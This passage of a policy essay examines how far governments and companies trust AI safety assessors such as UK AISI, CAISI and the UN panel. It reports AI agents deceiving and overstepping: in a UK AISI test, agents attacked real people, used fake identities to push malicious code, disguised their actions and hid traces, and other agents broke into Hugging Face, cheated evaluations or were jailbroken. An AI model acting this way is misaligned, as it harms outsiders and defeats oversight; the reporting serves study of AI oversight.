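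The prediction that findings against interest persuade more is hard to apply here, because Washington's interests conflict. It can use a weak Chinese model to boast and a dangerous one to justify restrictions. The K3 result supported Lutnick's earlier claim of American dominance but undercut the case for alarm. A Chinese reader could believe the result because it undercut that case, while ignoring its support for Lutnick's claim.

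Accusations from American politicians received a harsher reply. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would investigate whether Chinese companies had "distilled" American models, meaning trained their own models on the American models' answers. In Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026), the trade researcher Zhou Mi attributed the claim to anxiety and a "technological hegemony mindset". The state newspaper also relayed a report that evaluations had placed Kimi K3 close to the world's leading closed models. The next day, the joint test put K3 well behind, but it covered only hacking, so the two statements don't necessarily conflict.

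Editors at another Chinese publication accepted an American report's concession about Chinese strength and discounted its warning, almost exactly as the models of persuasion would predict. The publication, a journal of ideas called 文化纵横, translated a report on the dangers of Chinese AI from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), the version on the technology site 虎嗅网, has a headline that calls the report a rare admission by American hawks that they are losing on two fronts, but its introduction tells readers that the report does not represent objective fact and that they should read it critically.

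CNAS also wanted the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major model release. UK AISI's quick automated evaluations take one to two weeks, so a three-day report would leave very little time for elicitation. It would also be more likely to contain mistakes that a Chinese company could expose, and would look like a routine response to any Chinese success.

Only the South China Morning Post's reaction concerned one of the centre's own tests. The others show how Chinese commentators respond to American claims in general. All of these reactions are public statements and may not reflect private opinion. A Moonshot engineer might consider the joint test accurate, and editors at a state newspaper that praises Chinese models might doubt its figures.

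Chinese developers' behaviour offers a little more evidence of what they believe, but it is also ambiguous. If they believed the American findings on safeguards, they might strengthen them. GLM-5.2 did resist hijacking better than other open models, but Z.ai could have done that for its customers regardless of CAISI's findings. Its successor, GLM-5.3, was released in August 2026, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past its safeguards against misuse between 64% and 100% of the time. Z.ai may have disbelieved the earlier American findings, or believed them and considered strong safeguards pointless on a model that users can modify.

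Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and reported that the same attacks failed against Anthropic's protected models, a result one would expect a competitor to publish. But they could also cite CAISI's 17 September finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open model at hacking. Japan's AI safety institute also tested GLM-5.3 and found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Chinese officials may dismiss all three as members of one camp, but they can't object that the testers lacked access, because Z.ai released the model's weights publicly.

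### Chinese tests and Western readers

Western readers have little safety evidence from Chinese companies. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine had results available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested more models privately, but a company that publishes no results gives readers no figures to compare with those in an American report. Z.ai, for instance, published no results on hacking ability, hijacking or safeguards for GLM-5.2.

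Chinese authorities have begun building a benchmark for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory already tests models. Singer and colleagues consider the quality of Chinese tests sometimes unclear, which gives some idea of how Western specialists receive such work.

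Suppose the roles were reversed, and a Chinese ministry announced a comparison of "Chinese and adversary AI". Its laboratory reported that American models repeated Washington's narratives on Taiwan four times as often as Chinese models did. Even if the count were accurate, few people in Washington would accept it as a safety finding, and many would then distrust the hacking scores in the same report.

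A Chinese laboratory would also have to test closed American models with their filters on. If a model refused a hacking task, the laboratory could not tell whether the model was unable to do the task or had been restricted from doing it. An American company could, perhaps rightly, dismiss the result for that reason.

Open models avoid this difficulty. A Chinese laboratory could run ExploitBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, using CAISI's published settings, and report the scores. If the Chinese models scored as low as they did in CAISI's tests, the laboratory would be confirming an unwelcome result about its own country's products. If they scored much higher, CAISI would have to explain the difference to readers who could run the tests themselves.

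## The UK AI Security Institute and the companies it tests

Anyone can download the leading Chinese models, but OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private. A government that wants to test those models before release, with their filters off, has to ask the companies for access. Companies have often given the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) the access it asked for, although no British law requires them to. The institute has to convince them that its testing is worth the trouble, and convince everyone else that it isn't lenient with companies to keep its access.

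### What each side gets

In 2024 UK AISI wrote that an outside tester should check companies' claims about their models and also be a "constructive partner" in improving the models. These aims can conflict, because a company wants to hear about a fault privately and the public eventually needs to know about it. The institute also thought the science was too immature for it to certify a model as safe, so companies that take part can't officially fail or advertise a pass.

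The companies give the institute early copies of their models and let it switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. In return they get skilled testing, some of it informed by secret knowledge of attackers, and considerable discretion. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. The AI minister replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on access, for commercial and security reasons (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Outsiders therefore can't tell which companies refused.

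The institute's access to models improved over time. In May 2024 MPs expressed "major concern" that it could not access developers' future models, according to Research Professional News. That November the institute published the results of a joint test with the American centre of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had supplied before release. Narayan (2025) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* that the institute had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, some before release and some after.

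Ministers have shown little hurry to replace voluntary cooperation with law. When a parliamentary question in July 2025 raised statutory powers for the institute, the minister replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, and promised the institute nothing (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). By August 2026 Narayan was still defending the voluntary system but would not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

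### Staff, money and ministers

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that the institute's technical staff has grown from just over 30 in May 2024 to more than 100, even though it pays less than the private sector. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, reports that recruiting from leading laboratories helped the institute gain companies' trust. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, told CEPA that it succeeded because of early political will, freedom to operate, funding and talent. Bradley is not a neutral judge, but his point about funding is easy to confirm, since Bloomberg has called the institute the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

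People moving between government and the labs can also cause suspicion. The government let Matt Clifford take a senior job at Anthropic while he still chaired ARIA, Britain's agency for ambitious research. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the government how it had assessed conflicts of interest before making that decision. ARIA does not test models, but a rival of Anthropic could reasonably ask the same question about anyone who moves between a lab and the institute.

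The institute's legal position is weak. In July 2026 the government moved it from the science department to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister directly, according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also advising the then prime minister, Keir Starmer, on AI in May. Adam Beaumont was the institute's director in December 2025, but Henry de Zoete held the post by September 2026. By the standards that economists apply to central banks, the institute has hardly more protection than its American counterpart, so it has to demonstrate its independence through its actions.

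### What the companies did with the findings

CEPA reports that before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that would have allowed users to develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed them all. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the science department's annual report, say pre-release tests found dozens of vulnerabilities. The government told Parliament that the findings lead to "tangible changes" in models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*.

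No law required OpenAI to make these repairs, and it could have released the model unchanged, so they are fairly good evidence that its engineers believed the findings. However, the accounts come from interested parties. The government funds the institute, and a Google Public Policy Fellow wrote the CEPA article, while Google owns one of the laboratories that the institute tests. A count of repairs also means little without a count of rejected warnings, which nobody has published.

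Joint research also suggests that companies respect the institute's technical skill. AISI's list of publications includes work with Anthropic on data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from, and research agreements with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and Microsoft in May 2026. In July 2026 the institute described its attempts to defeat the internal monitors that AI companies use to watch their own models. A company would be unlikely to let people it considered amateurs do that. But researchers who write papers with a company's staff may find it harder to embarrass the company later.

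### Checking Anthropic's claims about Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release. Outsiders had reason to doubt this, since a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising it. CEPA reports that UK AISI was the only tester outside the United States with access, and that it published an evaluation within a week.

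Mythos was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But Quinn reported in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* that the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. CEPA went beyond this finding when it wrote that the institute had warned Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. Anthropic and the institute both gain from an alarming result, because dangerous models help to justify a testing budget. A skeptic should therefore give extra weight to the institute's caveat about its own finding.

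*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a month later a newer version of Mythos finished the same exercise in six of ten attempts, and a second exercise that no model had finished before in three of ten. The rise from three to six on the first exercise is weaker evidence of progress than it looks. If the two versions were equally good, luck alone would give the newer one at least six of their nine combined successes in 20 attempts almost one time in five. The first completions of the second exercise are better evidence of progress.

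### The agents that attacked real people

In July 2026 one of the institute's own tests went wrong. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that staff ran 122 times across seven models, with open internet access and the developers' filters off. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

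In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left instructions on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Agents in later runs found and used them, so the nine Mythos runs were not independent. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

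The institute took much of the blame. Staff had given the agents internet access to download tools and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as impossible within its limits, though other agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. Nobody was monitoring the runs live. The activity began on 25 July, but the first alert came on 28 July, when the security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped all the runs within an hour.

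The institute published its account in early August, paused its most dangerous hacking tests and said it planned to have METR, an American testing organisation, review the incident. On 1 October it announced that it had restricted internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and that it was resuming most of its work (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Three weeks later it published a further study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. Anthropic also carried out its own analysis (AISI, 2026).

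Outsiders disagreed about whom to blame. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies". *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker's article in Scientific American, focused on the companies' agents. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' tools.

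Admitting to the faulty prompts probably helped the institute's reputation for honesty, because outsiders would have had trouble discovering them and the institute could have left them out. The decision to disclose the incident at all is weaker evidence of honesty, because the maintainer and at least one member of the public had already come across the malicious code. The incident was plainly bad for the institute's reputation for competence. A company deciding whether to hand over an unreleased model without its filters has to worry about carelessness as well as dishonesty.

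The companies' later conduct does not settle the matter. Only weeks after the disclosure, OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release. The test took place during the pause, so the institute presumably left out its most dangerous exercises. Anthropic did not give the institute its next Mythos model, but the evidence suggests that the US government was the reason. Both companies had also reported incidents of their own that summer, which made it harder for them to complain.

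### Seventeen days without new American models

Britain had some warning that its access to new models might not last. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute was one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release. That same month the US government temporarily barred foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. OpenAI also restricted a new model at the administration's request, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) quotes a Commons committee's warning in July that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies".

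| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without a British test |
| 22 September | Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 24 September | Politico reports that the White House has asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until American agencies have tested them |
| 28 September | UK AISI publishes an unfavourable finding about GPT-6 Astra |
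| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed its request |

Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 was the first major model a company had withheld from the institute before launch, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist, and Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described a worry that Washington alone would review the most advanced AI. The government's public response was mild, with a Cabinet Office spokesperson saying that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra the week before, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

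Politico's report then suggested that Anthropic had not made the decision alone. A British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the White House had made the request (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and that it did this with every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

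This is a sensible precaution if a model can find holes in government software. But the request came from the office of Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who had reportedly helped to halt the American centre's public reports in June. His office had therefore restrained the two state assessors best able to publish independent findings about American models. A reader in Beijing could easily think this was the aim, though it may not have been.

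The practical loss was smaller than some headlines suggested. Kelly (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the companies had launched the three new models two days before Politico's story appeared, so the institute could presumably have tested the versions sold to the public. It would have lost access to the versions without filters, and therefore the chance to report a weakness before criminals could exploit it.

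The reasons for the reversal were as unclear as those for the request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Reuters saw the reversal as a sign of a softer American attitude to international safety work, but that the White House and the two companies did not immediately comment. No public evidence suggests that the quality of the institute's work affected either decision. Good testing can persuade a company's engineers, but it is of little use if another government tells the company to wait.

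Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called the Mythos 5.1 decision "just the start of what is to come" and thought it "unserious" to build British AI strategy on the institute for more than two years. He thinks Washington sees its lead in AI as a security asset and could see a network of foreign institutes with early access to American models as an attempt to govern them from abroad. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision a "worrying precedent", partly because the institute has more capacity than the American centre. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex concluded instead that an institute relying on companies to volunteer "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing compulsory.

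Parliament could require a company to submit a model before selling it in Britain, but it could not make the US government let the model out of the country. A bigger market doesn't guarantee access either. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, needed months of talks before it could begin testing Mythos 5 in September, and it still did not have Mythos 5.1.

The timing of the GPT-6 Astra report counts in the institute's favour, because an institute that softened its findings to protect its access would have had good reason to delay publication. Four days after the request became public, the institute published its finding that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on a target through software it relies on) more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

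### Praise and complaints

The Ada Lovelace Institute has praised UK AISI for "world-leading work", according to CEPA. The Ada Lovelace Institute's July 2026 report also credited UK AISI with world-class technical capacity, but complained that UK AISI depends on companies' cooperation and that its tests have no connection to regulatory action, so nobody has to act on the results, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The report calls for a regulator that can compel access, set conditions for release and step in when it finds harm.

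Selective publication is a more serious problem for credibility. By October 2025, the institute's blog had carried separate reports on only two named models tested before release, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. A December 2025 report pooled two years of results, and the institute published more about individual models in 2026. But in the January 2026 answer, Narayan promised to publish results only "where possible", so readers can't tell whether an unpublished result was embarrassing, secret or uninteresting.

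More openness would not remove every doubt, though. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of overseeing AI, including UK AISI, and argues that disclosure is no longer enough once a model can recognise a test and change its behaviour. Rost did all the ratings alone and presents the patterns as hypotheses. Still, the worry is not theoretical, because the institute itself has reported cheating by models in all of its hacking evaluations.

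The institute has also been slow to answer to Parliament. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026), the chair of the Commons business committee, complained in September 2026 that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting and had then proposed a date when MPs would be away. Byrne wrote that public institutions should not work with Parliament in this way. Because the institute has no statutory duties, such hearings are one of the few times it has to answer questions it did not choose.

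Another complaint dates from February 2025, when the government changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security". The government's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, had covered both subjects. The government said the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and the institute gained a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. Critics already suspected that ministers were losing interest in safety, partly because Britain had just joined the United States in refusing to sign an international agreement on AI. Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, assured Parliament in a letter that Britain could not ignore risks from the models themselves.

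The institute's publications mostly support Kyle. Since the change, it has tested whether models can copy themselves, whether they hide their abilities and whether they would sabotage safety research. It has also gone beyond narrow security questions to study how chatbots persuade people and inform voters. The new name may matter more abroad. A foreign official who sees a "security" institute working with British intelligence and police departments has some reason to treat it as part of the security services, whatever it publishes.

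### Could Britain be an honest broker?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the institute could act as an honest broker, especially on technical questions, because it has the talent and was not created by either AI superpower. CEPA finds that both Washington and Brussels respect it. Bradley can imagine it warning China about a catastrophic risk, such as a model that could help build a biological weapon.

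However, Bradley describes the partnership with Washington as "very robust" and rooted in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. These ties strengthen the institute's credibility in Washington but are more likely to weaken it in Beijing. The institute tested Kimi K3 jointly with the American centre, and American companies supply most of the unreleased models it is known to have tested. Britain also has commercial interests, including £1.6 billion of public money for its own AI industry.

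Britain has the stake in AI that Kydd thinks a mediator needs, but not the moderate position. Its findings can still be useful to Beijing when they go against Britain's interest. Chinese officials have little reason to take Britain's word that Kimi K3 trails American models. They have better reason to believe a British warning about Mythos or GPT-6 Astra, because such a warning could embarrass an ally and annoy companies that the institute needs. Unfortunately, Washington can hold those models back.

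Britain could act as a broker more easily if no one had to trust it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to research verification, meaning technical ways to check what others are doing with AI. If British researchers built a tool that Chinese and American engineers could both take apart, the engineers could judge it for themselves. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want the institute to help British firms win a larger share of the market for AI testing, which the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year to the country by 2030. If it did, foreign companies could suspect that its standards were meant to help British firms sell their services.

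## AI reports written by many countries

A government that doubts British tests might be more willing to believe a report its own experts helped write, as many governments were with the climate panel. Two international projects now produce AI reports this way. The International AI Safety Report grew out of a British summit, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is part of the United Nations. Both synthesize existing evidence and do not test models.

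### The report that began at Bletchley Park

Governments called for the safety report at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist in Montreal, to chair it. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February 2026.

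Britain still plays a large part in running the report. Nine of the 14 people in the secretariat work for UK AISI, and the other five work for Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. UK AISI therefore helps manage a review of the field in which it publishes its own tests.

More than 30 people write the report, and outside specialists comment on early drafts. A fuller draft then goes to companies, civil society groups, senior researchers and an advisory panel. Governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate the panel's members. The advisers give "technical feedback only", and the writers decide what to do with it. If a disagreement persists, the writers can record the dissenting view. Unlike the climate panel's summaries, the report does not need government approval, so no government can strike out a sentence.

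The writers can also use research that has not been peer reviewed. This helps them keep up with new models, but readers have to trust their judgment of sources. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, explains that the writers choose sources for originality, impact and openness about methods and limitations. Bommasani, a member of the 2026 writing group, considers the report the best synthesis available, but argues that it only gathers evidence and that AI researchers still need a process for reaching agreement.

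### The second edition without Washington

The American government backed the 2025 edition but declined to back the 2026 edition, Bengio confirmed. The number of countries with a nominee on the advisory panel fell from 30 to 29. China remained on the panel, and two researchers from Tsinghua University, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, were also among the report's senior advisers. Russia is not on the list of nominating countries, though Ukraine is.

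The change of president is a more likely cause of the American decision than any change in the report. Most of the work on the first edition was done under President Biden. In February 2025 Vice President J.D. Vance told the Paris summit, in remarks that Bommasani quotes, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". The report's procedures can hardly explain the decision, because they were much the same for both editions. The writers did narrow the subject to risks from the most advanced AI, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but an administration that disliked regulation would probably not have objected to that.

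The US government withdrew from the second edition, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the 2026 draft. The list of company reviewers includes no leading Chinese developer, although China's government took part.

### Forty experts and a disputed vote

The UN General Assembly agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI and settled the details in August 2025, without a vote. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) calls for one report a year, plus shorter briefs when the panel thinks them necessary. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer.

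Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the UN's AI panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). The developing countries wanted governments to guide the panel's administration and have more say in nominating experts. Rich countries fiercely opposed giving governments any such role. The two sides could not agree on detailed working rules, so they adopted a vague resolution. Oweke represented one side, but the resolution does lack rules for how the panel should settle disagreements.

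More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 of them, and the Assembly voted on the list as a whole. Member governments could nominate candidates but not appoint them. The United States and China have two members each, and Russia and Iran have one each.

The United States asked for a recorded vote, which took place on 12 February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that 117 countries voted in favour and the United States and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states recorded no vote. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The Inquirer also reports complaints that authoritarian governments might influence such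 bodies and that the UN had chosen the members in a "nontransparent way". Ukraine objected to the Russian member's links with a state-owned bank.

The panel had not yet met, so none of these objections concerned its findings. The complaint about transparency has some merit, because criteria such as "outstanding expertise" leave much room for choice when there are 2,600 candidates for 40 places. Oweke worries that four members hold their main jobs at big American technology companies. The limit of two members per employer does not stop one industry from supplying several.

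The UN supports the panel from its existing budget and from donations, which donors must make public. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation, paid for the first report. The United States and China did not contribute, so neither could punish the panel by cutting off a donation. But governments can still put pressure on it through the Assembly, which can reconsider the panel's mandate at the 2027–28 session, before the members' terms end in February 2029.

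### The panel's first findings

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. It warned that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI, and that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. It also listed questions it could not answer with confidence, such as how AI will affect jobs and how much it could help someone start a pandemic.

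A shorter brief followed in September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Over the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. The brief's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its more serious finding was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

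The panel did not soften this for the company's benefit, and it published the brief soon after the incident. But publishing that quickly meant releasing it as an "advance unedited version", and Oweke points out that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

### Too much alarm and too little blame

Some critics think the panel worries too much about catastrophe. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain that the July report puts the most advanced models and catastrophic risk first and covers the harms of existing systems much less thoroughly, without explaining why. They note that these priorities match the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members.

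This criticism is only partly fair. The report has long passages on deepfakes, child safety and the languages that AI serves badly. In one example, translation software turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia. But the panel's central warning, according to its website, is that safeguards are not keeping up with AI's capabilities, so someone who read only that warning would get the impression that Tucker and colleagues describe.

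Tucker and colleagues' complaints about procedure are stronger. The panel named its donors but not the amounts or conditions, and it published no declarations of members' interests. It is supposed to document scientific disagreement, yet it reported a "broad consensus" and said only that members need not endorse every point. It also warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but it relied heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of capture. Their criticism is more believable because one of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel and so had some reason to want it to look good.

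Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, finds the same report too timid. In Salvaggio's view, the panel tried to be neutral by defining AI without mentioning the people who design and train it, and so made their responsibility harder to see. The need to satisfy 40 people from so many countries may not explain this, because Salvaggio traces the same drift through earlier definitions from the OECD and the EU, whose members have much more in common.

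Bengio's role is awkward for both projects. He chairs the safety report, co-chairs the UN panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, and helps to lead LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI. Two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the 2026 safety report. When the two groups agree, for example that evidence about AI's risks tends to arrive too late for policymakers, a sceptic can reasonably count this as less than two independent opinions.

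### What a share in the work buys

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| How the chair was chosen | Britain commissioned Bengio | Members elected two co-chairs |
| What governments do | Nominate advisers, who comment on a draft | Nominate candidates and vote on the full list |
| Government approval of the text | None | None |
| Time from the decision to the first publication | About 6 months | About 21 months |
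| United States | Backed the 2025 edition but not the 2026 one | Voted against the members |
| China | Has a nominee among the advisers | Has two nationals among the members |

American participation did not lead the United States to accept either project. It gave up its place in the safety report, and it voted against the UN panel even though two of the panel's members were American. But this is weak evidence against joint authorship, because the US government had not chosen those two members. Neither project has tried letting rival governments appoint authors directly, which would give each government more of a stake but make the authors look less independent.

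China's acceptance is hard to interpret as well. *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted Bengio's warning about deceptive AI and catastrophic harm without objection. The Global Times was far more hostile that month when an American minister accused Chinese companies of copying. But the panel had given Beijing little to dislike. It described Chinese open models as "highly competitive", and its first brief on a particular incident concerned an American company. At the February vote, China asked the panel to make building poorer countries' AI capacity a "core issue", a different priority from testing the most capable models.

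A harder test would be a brief that found a serious fault in a leading Chinese model. If the two Chinese members endorsed it against their country's interest, US officials should give it more weight than another report from the American centre.

International membership slowed the UN panel, mostly before it began work. Governments needed 11 months to settle the terms and almost six more to appoint the members. The panel then wrote its first report in about three months. By comparison, Britain could simply choose a chair at Bletchley, and Bengio's team produced an interim report about six months later.

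The panel's mix of nationalities has not obviously weakened its language. Members from China, Russia and the United States put their names to a report stating that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions. However, governments excluded military AI from the UN panel's mandate, which leaves out the uses that rival governments may fear most.

The lack of an approval stage also makes the reports easier to ignore, because no government has endorsed them. The UN panel states in a disclaimer that its findings don't represent the views of the UN or any government.

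### Praise and use

Ministers from Britain and India wrote forewords to the 2026 safety report, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called it an "essential tool" for policymakers. Britain had commissioned the report and India was about to host the summit that would showcase it, so both ministers were partly praising their own governments' projects. Companies reviewed the draft, but this does not show that they changed anything because of it. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but those companies may have had reasons unrelated to the report, such as new laws or customers' demands.

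A report would count as used if a legislator wrote one of its findings into law, or if a company cited it as the reason for changing a release policy. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) describes an older UN body that has had this kind of influence, the committee on atomic radiation, which dates from 1955. The committee assesses the evidence but does not write rules, and bodies such as the IAEA draw on its work when they write safety standards. It has a narrow subject and is funded from the UN's regular budget, whereas the AI panel covers everything from jobs to child safety and depends partly on donations.

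So far, the UN has used the panel's report mainly in diplomacy. The report was the scientific starting point for a two-day meeting in Geneva in July, which Brookings describes as the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states. At the report's launch, Guterres told governments "do not wait". That advice was his own, because the panel is not allowed to recommend policies.

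### The call for a global framework

On 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted credible ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested governments could start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

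American support looks unlikely for now. The United States voted against the members of the UN panel, even though the panel has no power to regulate. In September, President Trump had technology executives sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The UN panel cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. A framework that neither country joined would leave out most of the industry.

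A testing regime would also need to make findings against particular companies' models, which neither group has done. A government can agree that safeguards in general are falling behind without admitting anything about its own companies. Accepting that one company's model can break into a bank and should stay off the market is a much bigger concession. The brief on OpenAI came closest to such a finding, but the panel's job is to weigh existing evidence, and it did not run the agents itself. If OpenAI had disputed what its agents did, the panel would have had no test results of its own to answer with.

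## Whether outsiders can repeat AI safety tests

When a company disputes a finding, the assessor can respond most directly by having someone else repeat the test. A critic can rerun the same code on the same model. A new team can build its own version of the test (replication) or check whether a different method leads to the same conclusion (confirmation). Each approach requires the assessor to publish different things.

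| Check | What the assessor has to publish | What agreement helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Code, questions, prompts, settings, exact model version and full logs | Invented or miscopied numbers |
| Replication | What the test measures, how the questions were chosen, the marking rules and the computing budget | Mistakes in the first team's code |
| Confirmation | A precise claim and its margin of error | Peculiarities of the first team's questions |

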